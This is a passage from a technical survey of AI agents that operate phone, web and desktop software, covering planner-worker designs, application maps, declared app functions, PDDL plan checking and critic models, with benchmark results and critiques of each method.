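
- Luna answers BREAK;
- the program detects a repeated screen, a lack of progress or a blocked target;
- Luna has taken 12 actions since it last received control;
- Luna has completed every planned sub-goal.

When Luna is stuck, Sol uses the screen, the history and the reason for the interruption to rewrite the sub-goal or the rest of the plan. In one run, Luna got stuck on an expense entry, so Sol instructed it to swipe left once and stop without saving. When no sub-goals remain, Sol does a final review, comparing the screen with the original instruction and its notes, and either ends the task or adds sub-goals. Success fell from 96.3% to 60.3% when Zhang ended each run at the first interruption, and to 74.4% without the final review.

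The tests used AndroidWorld, a benchmark with 116 types of phone task in 20 applications. Each agent attempted three versions of every type. Minitap, which also runs on Sol, was the strongest of the ten competing agents when tasks could take up to 100 actions.

| | ScopeAct | Minitap |
|---|---|---|
| Success with up to 100 actions | 96.3% | 92.8% |
| Cost per task | $0.104 | $0.542 |
| Time per task | 98 seconds | 230 seconds |
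| Large-model calls per task | 5.3 | 37.5 |

ScopeAct succeeded 81.0% of the time at a cost of $0.085 under the benchmark's official limit, which is 12 actions for a typical task. The savings are large, but they were measured on short tasks. ScopeAct averaged 14 actions per task, while the recorded expense claim took 493 steps.

### Carrying facts between applications

A worker filling in the portal can't see the receipt in the e-mail, so the system has to give it the amount. The planner can do this by keeping notes. In ScopeAct these can hold 3,000 characters, and Sol is prompted to record each date, name and value in the exact form the task needs. Fairy uses a separate model to collect facts from the screen. This model runs only after an action that completed or advanced the sub-goal, so facts from mistaken steps are less likely to end up in the notes.

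The planner can also copy a value into the text of the next sub-goal. In Yu and colleagues' system, the planner writes a tag where the value should go, identifying the worker and the round that produced the result. A program replaces the tag with the text or a file path before the next worker starts. Workers save larger items, such as the receipts themselves, as files in a shared folder and report the files' locations. Workers can't message one another, and each sees only its own instruction.

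Suppose the instruction is "enter the Menlo Park stay". The worker doesn't have the amount, so it has to find the receipt again or guess. The instruction "Enter the Menlo Park stay as accommodation, $2,353.99" avoids this problem if the planner copied the right figure. When Yu and colleagues replaced their method with simple instructions to continue or finish, success on the 51 tasks fell from 20 (39.2%) to 14 (27.5%). Success on file searches did not fall, perhaps because a worker with its own file needs little information from the other workers.

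*MemU-Bench* (2026) describes two cases in which a phone agent lost details it needed because it kept only summaries of what it had seen. One summary included a person's name but not the phone number, so the agent had to find the business card again before it could call. Another omitted exact arrival times. The agent searched for them in the application, read a wrong time and failed the task.

Performance tends to fall as tasks involve more applications. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), an agent called M3A completed 46.4% of tasks in one application and 30.0% of tasks in four. Agent S2, a successor to Agent S, dropped from 50.0% to 10.0%. The paper identifies transferring information between applications as the main bottleneck for agents' memory. However, the benchmark had only ten four-application tasks, and they may have been harder for other reasons.

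*Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, attributes 6.0% of failures to coordination between applications. A typical example is an agent that copies a chart in Excel but never pastes it into Word. That share depends on how many commands involved two applications, so it doesn't show how likely an agent is to fail each time it moves between them. Agents also lost details within a single application, for instance by changing a font but forgetting the requested size.

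Some information is hard to put into words. Yu and colleagues compared their planner with a single worker on OSWorld against the worker's model acting alone. With the planner, success rose from 51.1% to 78.7% on spreadsheet tasks but fell from 63.0% to 45.7% in the Chrome browser and from 80.8% to 65.4% in the image editor GIMP. A spreadsheet instruction can name a cell and a formula, but work in GIMP often depends on what the picture looked like a moment ago, and the planner received only text. In one Chrome task, the next worker failed despite getting a 4,387-character history of the previous round.

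### How large a sub-goal should be

Errors are harder to catch when a sub-goal is large. If a worker's whole assignment is to complete the report from the e-mails, it can enter a misread total in the form before anything checks it. Ending the assignment with a list of totals lets a verifier compare them with the receipts straight away. A sub-goal can also be too small. "Click the Amount box" requires another handover after one action, and it assumes that the portal has such a box, on a screen the planner may never have seen.

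A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each step has a chance $e$ of an error that the worker misses, a check at the end of the sub-goal always catches it, and the worker then starts the sub-goal again. If each handover and check costs as much as $h$ steps, a sub-goal of $m$ steps has an average cost per useful step of

$$\frac{m+h}{m\,(1-e)^m}.$$

With $e = 0.02$ and $h = 3$, the formula gives 2.6 steps when $m = 2$, 1.6 when $m = 11$ and 2.9 when $m = 50$. The best sub-goal size here is 11 steps, but it drops to six at an error rate of 5%. The formula makes large sub-goals look better than they are, because real checks miss errors and a worker can't start again after sending a message.

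Actual sub-goals are often about this size. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into an average of 9.2 sub-goals each. Agents took an average of 6.2 steps on the sub-goals they completed and 18.7 on those they made progress on but never finished. A worker still busy after 15 or 20 steps may therefore be stuck, and ScopeAct's limit of 12 actions would interrupt it by then. Yu and colleagues allow 25 steps, a compromise between letting a stuck worker repeat its actions and cutting off a substantial sub-goal.

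If each sub-goal took 6.2 steps, the recorded expense claim would contain about 80 sub-goals. The ten in the table would average 49 steps each, so most of them need their own list of smaller sub-goals. The resulting plan is a graph at the top level, with a hierarchy of smaller sub-goals beneath it.

The number of steps is only a guide to where a sub-goal should end. Sol's prompt gives a more practical rule: a sub-goal should continue until something needs reading, because Luna can't compare or remember what it reads. A sub-goal can cover several screens, or include filling in and saving an entire form. Keypads are an exception, because Luna loses its place among similar keys and needs a separate sub-goal for each digit. In the expense claim, a sub-goal would end when the Menlo Park receipt opens, since Sol must read the total before it can supply the amount for the portal.

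Zhang also tested both extremes of delegation, again with up to 100 actions per task:

| What Luna receives | Success | Large-model calls | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole task as one sub-goal | 16.7% | 0 | $0.003 |
| Sub-goals written by Sol | 96.3% | 5.3 | $0.104 |
| Nothing; Sol selects every action | 79.9% | 20.0 | $0.600 |

Medium-sized sub-goals clearly worked best, but the setups also differed in other ways. With the whole task as one sub-goal, Luna had no prepared text and no help when it got stuck. When Sol selected every action, the agent had no separate plan, rescue or final review. A cleaner experiment would keep all of these and change only the size of the sub-goals.

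The planner also has to decide how much of the plan to write in advance. In 215 of ScopeAct's 348 runs, Sol added sub-goals at a review after Luna had finished the planned ones. This is partly by design, because the prompt tells Sol to end the plan at any screen it needs to read.

*Eureka* (2026) compares planning strategies on 16,000 task graphs for scientific research. Planning everything at the start had the highest median cost, 11,573.5 in the paper's units. The strategy with the lowest, 4,506.0, extended the plan only when the ready set ran short, and stopped where later sub-goals depended on results that were not yet available. It made nine round trips to the planner. Another strategy made only six but had a higher cost because it planned distant work too soon. The comparison doesn't measure success or involve operating software. Still, the same problem arises in the expense claim,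 where the planner could leave "fill in the expense lines" as a single entry until the draft is open and the portal's fields are visible.

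## Planning with maps of applications and lists of their functions

A planner that already has information about the portal's screens can plan the expense lines before the draft is open. This information can come from a map of the application, which a program usually makes before the task begins, or from a list of functions that the developers have written for other programs to call.

### Screens as nodes, actions as edges

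An application map is a directed graph in which each node is a kind of screen and each edge is an action that leads from one kind of screen to another. Take an invented expense application with six screens and eight edges:

| From | Action | To |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Tap "Reports" | Reports |
| Home | Tap "New report" | New report |
| Reports | Tap the back arrow | Home |
| New report | Tap "Add receipt" | Receipts |
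| Receipts | Choose a receipt | New report |
| New report | Tap "Continue" | Review |
| Review | Tap "Edit" | New report |
| Review | Tap "Submit" | Submitted |

Typing a title into the New report screen changes its contents but doesn't open another screen. *UI-KOBE* (Chai, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) records such actions as loops from a node to itself, with a note of what changes.

The nodes are kinds of screen because no map could hold every screen that an application can show. New report looks different for every trip, but its buttons always lead to the same places. Let $\alpha(s)$ be the node for the application's state $s$, and let $\mathcal{T}$ again be the transition function. Merging two states into one node is safe if every action leads from both of them to the same node:

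$$\alpha(s)=\alpha(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\mathcal{T}(s,a))=\alpha(\mathcal{T}(s',a)).$$

Appearance is a poor guide to whether a map should treat two screens as the same. Chai and colleagues merge the result pages of different searches, whatever they list, but keep the screen for choosing where a journey starts separate from the almost identical screen for choosing where it ends. In real applications, a button's effect also sometimes depends on earlier actions, for example when "Submit" works only after the user has attached a receipt.

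Merging too many pages adds routes to the map that don't exist in the application. Suppose Home also had a button that opened a page for browsing old receipts, with no way to add them to a report. If the map merged that page with Receipts, it would show a route from Home through Receipts to New report, and an agent following that route could get stuck on the page of old receipts.

Merging too few similar pages wastes exploration. If ten result pages with eight buttons each became ten nodes, trying every button would take 80 of the 300 steps that Chai and colleagues allow for each application, instead of 8. Some duplicates survived their clean-up because the page descriptions included too much temporary detail. An agent on one copy of a screen then couldn't see the actions recorded on the other.

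### Building a map

One way to build a map is to analyse the application's code. *Agent+P* (Ma, Xiao and Ye, 2025) does this for Android apps, using programs that list an app's full screens, dialogs and reusable panels, which become the map's nodes. The programs then look for calls that open another screen and trace each one back to the button that triggers it. This method can find screens that an agent exploring the app would rarely reach, but it can also include transitions that never happen. It needs a copy of the app to analyse, so it would be hard to use on a web portal that runs mostly on a company's server.

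The alternative is to operate the application and note what happens. UI-KOBE's explorer works in a loop:

1. It takes a screenshot, and a model describes the page, its current values and the elements a user could operate.
2. It compares the description with those of known nodes. If one is similar enough, a model compares the two screenshots as well. The explorer updates the known node if they match and adds a new one if they don't.
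3. It picks an element it hasn't tried and performs a single action, such as a tap or some typing.
4. It identifies the resulting screen in the same way and records an edge with the action and its effect.

Occasionally, the explorer replays a known route to a neglected screen and continues from there. A model then audits the map, merging duplicate nodes and flagging edges whose effect doesn't match the action so that the explorer can retry them. The system also turns specific actions into templates. For instance, "Type Starbucks" becomes an action for typing any search term. The finished maps averaged 54 nodes and 226 edges and cost $6.20 each. The paper gives the average building time as 3.2 hours in one place and 6.4 in another.

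The audit misses some errors. If the explorer means to tap one button but hits its neighbour, the map stores the neighbour's destination under the intended button, and the result can look plausible. Chai and colleagues had more trouble when they let one edge stand for a whole routine, such as "search for coffee shops". The model performing the routine sometimes got part of it wrong, and the map lacked the screens in between.

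A program that explores an expense application by trying every button will eventually submit a report, so it needs a test account. Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2026) used disposable accounts for their system, TAG-Nav, in *Not All Graphs Are Maps*. On about 70% of its walks through an app, TAG-Nav's explorer also tries to undo each action and checks that it is back on the same screen before trying another.

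### Finding a route

In the invented application, Reports and New report are one action from Home, Receipts and Review are two, and Submitted is three. The shortest route to Submitted is Home → New report → Review → Submitted, but it doesn't work for the expense claim because it submits a report without a receipt. The planner has to add Receipts as a stop, which gives Home → New report → Receipts → New report → Review → Submitted, or five actions. The sub-goals determine which screens the agent must visit, and the map shows how to get from one to the next.

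Agent+P automates the search for one destination at a time. A language model reads the request and picks a target screen from the map. The system then writes the map as a planning problem in PDDL, whose only action is moving along an edge, and a classical planner finds the shortest route. An existing agent receives the route as written instructions and carries them out. If there is no route, the agent receives a list of nearby screens instead. The model reconsiders the target during the run. Its choice was right on 40 of 44 tasks at first and on all 44 by the fourth step.

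Ma and colleagues added Agent+P to four agents. They report success rates for all 116 AndroidWorld tasks and for the 44 tasks in five apps where agents failed most often:

| Agent | 44 hard tasks, without → with the map | All 116 tasks, without → with the map |
|---|---|---|
| DroidRun | 15.9% → 28.4% | 77.6% → 78.4% |
| MobileUse | 9.1% → 11.4% | 51.7% → 62.9% |
| T3A | 24.3% → 38.6% | 62.1% → 63.8% |
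| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 58.1% → 62.8% | 80.2% → 82.8% |

The 14.32-point gain reported in the abstract is for T3A on the hard tasks. Across the full benchmark, the gains range from 0.9 to 11.2 points. The hard-task and full-benchmark results are also inconsistent. On its own, DroidRun completed 7 of the 44 hard tasks, so it could have completed at most 79 of all 116 tasks, but the full results list 90. The test conditions must have differed, and the smaller gains are safer to rely on.

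Most agents needed fewer steps with the routes. OpenAI's agent averaged 12.6 steps on the hard tasks with the map and 22.4 without it. Its time per task hardly changed, probably because planning takes time. In a separate test, agents had to find the privacy policy in each of AndroidWorld's 20 apps, and the map raised the success rate of OpenAI's agent from 60% to 100%.

It is less clear that the classical planner matters. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with breadth-first search, T3A's success rate on the hard tasks fell from 38.6% to 25.0%. The drop is puzzling because breadth-first search also finds a shortest route when all actions are weighted equally. The two versions probably differed in the guidance they gave the agent.

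Qin, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent*, don't pick a target screen first. Their system scores each action on the map by the chance that random actions after it would complete the request:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{1}{|A(s')|}\sum_{a' \in A(s')} Q(s',a').$$

Here $s'$ is the screen that action $a$ leads to, $A(s')$ is the set of actions available there, and $r(s,a)$ is 1 if the action completes the request and 0 if it doesn't. The sum stops when the request is complete or the agent has used up its actions.

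Suppose the agent has three actions to get from Home to Submitted. If it taps "New report", it then has a 1 in 2 chance of choosing "Continue" and, after that, a 1 in 2 chance of choosing "Submit", so the score is 1/4. If it taps "Reports", it can't reach Submitted in the two actions left, so the score is 0. Choosing the action with the higher score at each screen leads to Submitted.

In the real system, a small trained model estimates these scores, and a tree search uses the estimates to decide which branches to extend. GPT-4o then checks the best routes in a single call and fills in details from the request. The model UI-TARS-2B carries out the plan. The system also shortens the search by combining actions that often follow one another into one. It builds these combined actions from individual actions it has already recorded, so the screens in between stay on the map.

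Qin and colleagues report that their system succeeded on 52.6% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 33.0% for UI-TARS-7B, a larger model acting alone. It also beat UI-TARS-7B by 22.8 points on 92 web tasks and by 31.1 points on DroidTask, a set of 158 phone tasks. UI-TARS-2B alone scored only 6.9% on AndroidWorld, so the map and the planning around it clearly made a large difference. AppAgentX, another system that reuses recorded actions, scored higher on AndroidWorld, at 62.5%, but took 16 seconds per step, compared with 2.8 for the newer system from Qin and colleagues.

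### Using a map as guidance

TAG-Nav gives the agent looser directions. Before any request arrives, a model writes a record for each screen, describing the page, the requests it satisfies, the main pages leading to it and any confusing points. For example, the record for YouTube's watch history lists Home, Library and History and explains that the Library icon is labeled "You". When a request arrives, the system adds the most suitable record to the agent's instructions as ordinary text. The agent still chooses every action, so a small mistake in the directions won't necessarily stop it.

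Orsini and colleagues tested agents on 84 requests in six Android apps, measuring only whether they reached the right page. Qwen-VL-Max succeeded on 60 requests with TAG-Nav and 50 without it. UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded on 49 with TAG-Nav and 44 without it. Neither gain is statistically significant ($p = 0.08$ and $p = 0.38$).

UI-KOBE's agent also plans one step at a time. At each step, it finds the current screen on the map and gives the model a list of the actions recorded there, with their effects. The model picks one, proposes an action of its own or marks the task as finished. In this setup, the score of Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, rose from 58.6% to 70.7% on AndroidWorld and from 26% to 61% on A3, a benchmark that uses live online apps. The map may not account for the whole gain, because the baseline was the model alone and UI-KOBE's agent also keeps notes on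 its progress.

Maps appear to help weaker agents most. On A3, the two smaller Qwen models gained 35 and 36 points, and the largest gained 26. OpenAI's agent, the strongest of the four that used Agent+P, gained only 2.6 points on the full AndroidWorld benchmark. ScopeAct, with newer models and up to 100 actions per task, has since done better on AndroidWorld without a map made in advance. A map might be more valuable for an application absent from every model's training data, such as a company's own expense portal, but none of these studies tested such an application.

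### Which maps help

Orsini and colleagues argue that even a large map is useful only if it contains the page the user wants and a route there without detours. TAG-Nav's explorer performed 12,935 forward actions in the six apps, yet the maps contained the right page for only 55 of the 84 requests. The Amazon map, with 287 records, covered 8 of 17 requests, while the Settings map, with 94 records, covered 7 of 9.

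To separate the two properties, they gave Qwen-VL-Max different combinations of target pages and routes:

| Source of the map | Requests that reached the right page |
|---|---|
| No map | 59.5% |
| Random exploration | 64.3% |
| TAG-Nav's exploration | 71.4% |
| TAG-Nav's routes, with targets chosen by people | 70.2% |
| TAG-Nav's targets, with routes made by people | 79.8% |
| Targets and routes both from people | 66.7% |

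Better routes added seven successes to TAG-Nav's result, while better targets added none. The routes from human-made maps were shorter, averaging 2.9 main pages against 6.0. According to Orsini and colleagues, the completely human-made maps did worse because they covered fewer pages.

The case for clean routes is reasonable, but other parts of the argument are weaker. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, random exploration led to 54 successes and TAG-Nav's more systematic exploration to 49. Agents succeeded on 58% of runs when the route had one or two main pages and on 38% when it had five or more, but pages at the end of long routes are also harder to find. Of 48 failures with TAG-Nav, 22 came from choosing the wrong record, as when a request for saved payment cards led the agent to Amazon's saved shopping lists. Supplying the right targets should have prevented such mistakes, so it is odd that the success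 rate didn't rise.

A general guide to the app, written by a person and giving no specific routes, did about as well as the full map. On 80 of the requests, UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded 35 times without help, 39 times with the map and 41 times with the guide. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but a guide is simpler, so it is worth trying a page of written advice before mapping an application.

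### When an update moves a button

Suppose an update to the invented application moves the "New report" button from Home to Reports. The planner still has the old map, so its route begins with a button that is no longer there. The agent can repair the map as follows:

1. It can't find the button on Home, so it deletes the edge from Home to New report.
2. The planner searches again. The only other edges into New report start at Receipts and Review, and the agent can reach those screens only through New report. The map now contains no route to Submitted.
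3. The agent explores. It opens Reports, finds a button that isn't on the map, taps it and recognises New report.
4. It adds an edge from Reports to New report. The full route is now Home → Reports → New report → Receipts → New report → Review → Submitted, which takes six actions instead of five.

The other seven edges are still correct, so the agent doesn't have to map the whole application again.

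Deleting the old edge is as important as adding the new one. Agent+P can correct the action on an edge, add an edge or add a node, but it has no rule for deleting an edge. The old shortcut would therefore stay on the map, and the planner would choose it again on the next run because it is shorter. Updating the map still seems worthwhile, since T3A completed 38.6% of the hard tasks with Agent+P's updates and 34.1% without them. UI-KOBE doesn't change its map during tasks, so its agent would have to work around the missing button on every run until someone restarted the explorer.

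Orsini and colleagues tested outdated maps on 27 tasks in Instagram and eBay. After both apps were updated, the number of successes fell from 14 to 11 with the old maps, but it also fell by three without maps. On eBay alone, however, the agent completed two more tasks with the maps than without them before the update, and one fewer afterwards. The test included too few tasks to show whether outdated maps mislead agents.

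### Functions that applications declare

Agents don't have to follow these routes if developers declare what their application can do. Each declaration gives a function's name, purpose, inputs and result. The expense application might declare `create_report(trip, cost_centre)`, which returns the number of a new draft, and `attach_receipt(report, file)`. An agent that calls `create_report` doesn't need to know where the "New report" button is, so moving the button doesn't affect it.

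For Apple's devices, developers write these declarations with a framework called App Intents, and Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, calls the functions. Android's counterpart, AppFunctions, lets apps offer functions to assistants on the phone. The Model Context Protocol works across operating systems. A program called a server sends the agent the list of functions and carries out the calls.

Apple introduced Siri AI in June 2026 and released it to developers for testing (Apple, 2026). The newsletter *Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference 2026* reports that App Intents is now the only supported way for Siri to call functions in other companies' apps, and that Siri can't see or use an action that an app hasn't declared. Early support varied by app. In July, 9to5Mac reported that Siri AI could read an electric car's battery level through the Tessie and Ford apps, but apparently not through Tesla's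 own app.

In November, Apple began to let any app offer actions of any kind. Tsai's *Siri AI Open to "All" Developers* (2026) quotes the company's announcement of a developer preview, which also introduces skills. A skill describes how Siri AI can combine several actions, so it is in effect a small plan written by the app's developer. Developers can test their apps internally now but can't submit them to the App Store until spring, according to iClarified's *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (2026). TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), an AI-written summary of a podcast, mentions a limit of about 40 actions per app.

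Google also lets its Gemini assistant operate Android apps through their screens. Gemini opens the app on a virtual screen, taps through it and stops before the checkout so that the user can confirm. The feature began in March 2026 with six apps. By November, Google's list of permitted apps had 134 entries, 20 of them tests, according to *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026). The Indian food-delivery app Zomato is on the list, but Gemini can't operate its rival Swiggy, which isn't. Microsoft Word and Outlook are on the list, but Gemini can't yet work inside them.

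Maps and declared functions have different strengths:

| | Application map | Declared functions |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any application the agent may open, but only the screens the explorer found | Only applications whose developers took part, and only the actions they chose |
| Upkeep | The agent's operator repairs the map after updates | The developer maintains the functions along with the application |
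| Reliability | The agent must recognise each screen and hit the right button | One call replaces many taps and can return a result or an error |

The reliability row describes only how the two methods work, because none of the four studies of maps compared maps with declared functions. Using a function also doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes. If the agent misreads the Menlo Park receipt, the call will still succeed and the portal will store the wrong amount.

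Coverage is likely to matter most for an agent that works across several applications. If a claim uses five applications and just one of them, such as a bank site, has no functions, the agent has to operate that one through the screen. Mapping all five would cost about $31 at UI-KOBE's average price, plus the cost of repairing the maps after updates, which is a lot for one claim but little for a company that files hundreds.

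### Joining several applications in one plan

Each of these maps covers a single application, so the planner has to join them itself to plan the expense claim. UI-KOBE's audit treats a jump to another app as a sign of an error, although a "Share" button that sends a receipt from the mail program to the portal could be a useful shortcut.

The planner should search each application's map separately instead of combining the maps into one graph of every possible situation. This works because moving around the bank site doesn't change which screen the mail program is showing. With five applications and 54 screens in each, a combined graph would have $54^5$, or about 459 million, combinations of open screens, while separate searches cover at most 270 screens in total. The arrows of the task graph then connect the applications.

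For each sub-goal, the planner then chooses between a function and a route. Suppose the mail program and the portal each declare a few functions and the bank site declares none. Part of the plan might look like this:

| Sub-goal | How the agent reaches it |
|---|---|
| Collect the receipts | Mail program's search function |
| List the bank charges | Route on the map of the bank site |
| Create the new report | Portal's `create_report` function |
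| Attach the files | Route on the map of the portal |
| Submit | Route on the map of the portal |

When an agent can either call a function or follow a route on the map, it usually makes sense to try the function first. Suppose a call takes one step and works with probability $p$, and the route takes $n$ steps and always works. Trying the function first and following the route if it fails takes an average of $1 + (1-p)n$ steps, which is less than $n$ whenever $p > 1/n$. For a six-step route, this saves steps on average if the function works more than one time in six.

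The calculation assumes that a failed call has no effect. If the portal creates the draft but its reply never arrives, an agent that then uses the screen instead will create a second report. The agent should look for an existing draft before it tries again.

When an agent switches from a function to the screen, the screen may also not show the result of a successful call. After `create_report` creates a draft, the portal's window may still show Home or an old list of reports. The call has changed the portal's saved data but not the agent's position on the map. The agent has to refresh the screen and use the draft's number to open the right report before it follows the route for attaching files.

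A planner with more methods to choose from can also choose badly, as the agents in *HybridCUA* did when they first received a command line. Declared functions could cause the same problem, especially if several applications have functions with similar names. The planner can reduce the risk by giving each worker only the functions and the part of the map it needs for its sub-goal.

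## Checking a sub-goal before it is carried out

The agent now has a task graph for the expense claim, with a function or a route for each sub-goal. Some mistakes in such a plan are cheap to find before the agent acts and expensive to repair afterwards. Before it starts the sub-goal "submit the report", for example, the agent needs the answers to six questions:

| Question | For "submit the report" | Where the answer comes from |
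|---|---|---|
| Does it serve the request? | The report covers the right trip | The request, read by a model or the user |
| Is it possible now? | The portal is up and the agent is logged in | The current screen |
| Are its inputs available? | The agent has the draft's number | The planner's notes |
| Is it in the right order? | The lines and attachments are complete | A domain model |
| Is it permitted? | Company rules cover these expenses, and the user has agreed to the submission | The rules and the user |
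| Can it be undone? | The portal may allow a withdrawal, but the approver's e-mail has gone out | Knowledge of the portal |

The agent in *WorldGUI* (2025) runs two checks before it acts and a third after each action. One module reviews the whole plan as soon as the planner has written it. Before each subtask, another module checks the machine's current state and decides whether the agent should carry out the subtask, change it or skip it. This second check is necessary because a sound plan can go out of date. For example, if a portal fills in the employee number by itself, the agent no longer needs to look it up.

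### Preconditions and effects

The planning languages STRIPS and PDDL make the question of order a mechanical one. They use a domain model, which describes the available actions, what must be true before each one (its preconditions) and what each one changes (its effects). In PDDL, submitting the report might look like this:

```
(:action submit-report
  :parameters (?r - report)
  :precondition (and (draft ?r)
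                     (lines-complete ?r)
                     (receipts-attached ?r))
  :effect (and (submitted ?r)
               (not (draft ?r))))
```

The symbol `?r` stands for any report. The action requires the report to be a draft with complete lines and attached receipts. Afterwards the report counts as submitted and is no longer a draft.

A state in this system is a set of facts $S$. An action $a$ can run if $S$ contains all its preconditions, $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq S$. It then removes some facts and adds others:

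$$S' = (S \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

A plan is valid if every action can run when its turn comes and the last state contains the goal.

Suppose the model has three more actions. `create-report` needs nothing and adds `draft`. `fill-lines` needs `draft` and adds `lines-complete`, and `attach-receipts` needs `draft` and adds `receipts-attached`. A careless planner proposes to create the report, fill in the lines, submit, and then attach the receipts. The checking program works through the plan from an empty state:

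| Action | Facts it needs | Facts true at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create-report` | None | None | Adds `draft` |
| `fill-lines` | `draft` | `draft` | Adds `lines-complete` |
| `submit-report` | `draft`, `lines-complete`, `receipts-attached` | `draft`, `lines-complete` | Rejected: `receipts-attached` is missing |

The program can reject the plan by comparing two sets, without understanding expenses. Only `attach-receipts` adds the missing fact, so the planner has to move that action ahead of the submission, after which the plan passes the check.

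### What the check proves, and who writes the model

A plan that passes is consistent with the domain model, but the domain model may not match the software. If its writer forgot the precondition `receipts-attached`, the careless plan would pass too. An unnecessary precondition can make the checker reject good plans. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), the sample domain file given to the language model requires the user to be logged in to search for a product. Most shops let anyone search, so a checker using that file would wrongly reject plans that search without logging in.

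The check also assumes that every action has its intended effect. If the agent attaches the wrong file, the model still records `receipts-attached`. Classical planning treats any fact absent from the set as false, but for an agent that fact may be unknown because the right screen hasn't been opened yet. The check doesn't cover the user's intent, so a plan that correctly files a claim for last year's trip is valid even if the user meant a different trip.

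An application's developer would be well placed to write its domain model, by publishing preconditions along with the declared functions. For most software, though, a language model will have to write the preconditions. Aghzal and colleagues asked a model to write a plan in PDDL and then a domain file to fit it, so that each action's preconditions hold by the time the plan reaches that action. A domain file written this way can't expose a mistake in the plan. For an independent check, the agent should write the domain model before the plan, using the application's documentation or trial runs.

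Failed runs are a good source of corrections. In a case from *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026), an agent had the right résumé file in its plan but skipped a required step before writing the e-mail. A separate critic model reviewed the record of the run and found the omission. The system then rewrote its stored instructions, which are in ordinary language, to include attaching the file and verifying it. This in effect added the missing precondition, and the second attempt succeeded.

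### Plans in PDDL and in plain language

Aghzal and colleagues tested whether web agents fail because of bad plans or bad execution. They used 104 tasks on live websites from the Mind2Web-Live benchmark, where experts had marked the intermediate points that each task must pass through. GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, turned these points into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. The same model then wrote its own plans, once in plain language and once in PDDL, and carried out all three sets of plans.

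| | Human-based plan | Plain language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-goals per plan | 3.04 | 5.51 | 4.39 |
| Actions per task | 7.08 | 11.94 | 8.89 |
| Human steps with one exact counterpart | – | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps missing from the plan | – | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Planned steps with no human counterpart | – | 29.4% | 15.4% |

PDDL plans were shorter and had about half the share of unnecessary steps. When executed, they did almost as well as the human-based plans, while the plain-language plans did worse. One plain-language plan, for a winter coat on clearance, began by clicking menu sections and filters that the model had only assumed existed.

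The improvement seems to come from the format itself, because no program in the pipeline tests the preconditions. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the model that judged whether each sub-goal was complete also received the domain file when the plan was in PDDL, which may have changed its verdicts. Resemblance to a human plan is also an imperfect measure of quality. When the agent replanned after a failure, the share of human steps missing from its PDDL plans rose to 14.5%, yet it completed more sub-goals. Part of that rise occurred because the planner is prompted to leave out steps it has already completed.

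More importantly, the agents often failed to execute even the human-based plans. GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its jumps to a web address led to a page that didn't exist. These are small models that read pages as text, and a language model graded the results (the researchers agreed with it in 43 of the 50 cases they examined), so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. But *NaturalGAIA* (2025) found a similar pattern with a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's planning error rate was only 2.9%, while operational errors, the most common kind for every agent tested, ranged from 19% to 30%.

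A perfect check of the plan would therefore not have prevented most of these failures. To prevent them, the agent also has to check the individual actions within each sub-goal.

### Critics that judge an action in advance

A domain model cannot check whether a click will land on the right button. Several groups have trained critics to check this, starting with GUI-Critic-R1, a critic for phone agents presented in *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It receives the instruction, the history, the current screenshot and the proposed action. It then describes the screen, predicts what the action will do, and gives a verdict with a suggested alternative. In one example, the user wants to rename an audio recording but the agent proposes tapping the delete button, and the critic flags the tap as a mistake before it is carried out.

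Wanyan and colleagues took correct actions from recorded successful runs and collected wrong ones by letting a model attempt the same steps. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 11,000 of these examples. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

$$r = 0.8\,r_{\text{verdict}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{suggestion}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}},$$

in which the terms stand for a correct verdict, a useful suggestion and the required layout.

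Training raised the critic's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.2% on new instructions, but only from 57.0% to 58.8% on unfamiliar phone apps and from 59.1% to 63.1% on websites, so the training carried over poorly to new software. On AndroidWorld, the trained critic raised an agent's success rate from 22.4% to 27.6%, or six more tasks out of 116. Using GPT-4o as the critic made no difference.

Later critics are better, but not by much. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had people label 738 proposed actions on phones, websites and desktops. Their critic judged 68.0% of them correctly, compared with 68.2% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for GUI-Critic-R1. With the new critic, the success rate of the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld rose from 29.2% to 31.0%.

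A mediocre critic can do harm when it advises a capable agent, as the tests by Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, show. Their system, HiViG, draws a red cross on the screenshot at the exact point where the agent intends to click, so the critic judges the click itself and not the agent's description of it. It also keeps a short record of what the agent has achieved so far. The table gives average success across web, phone and desktop tasks:

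| Agent | Alone | With GUI-Critic-R1 | With HiViG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 31.0% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.4% | 36.1% | 50.4% |

Most of HiViG's gain may come from its record of progress rather than from checking actions. On the web tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 30.5% alone, 35.1% with the check, 42.9% with the record and 45.5% with both. The record also added less delay than the check. In a timing test with Qwen3-VL-32B, a step took 8.2 seconds with neither, 11.5 with the record, 15.2 with the check and 17.4 with both. *GAIA* (2026) argues that critics should give quick judgements because long written reasoning adds delay at every step.

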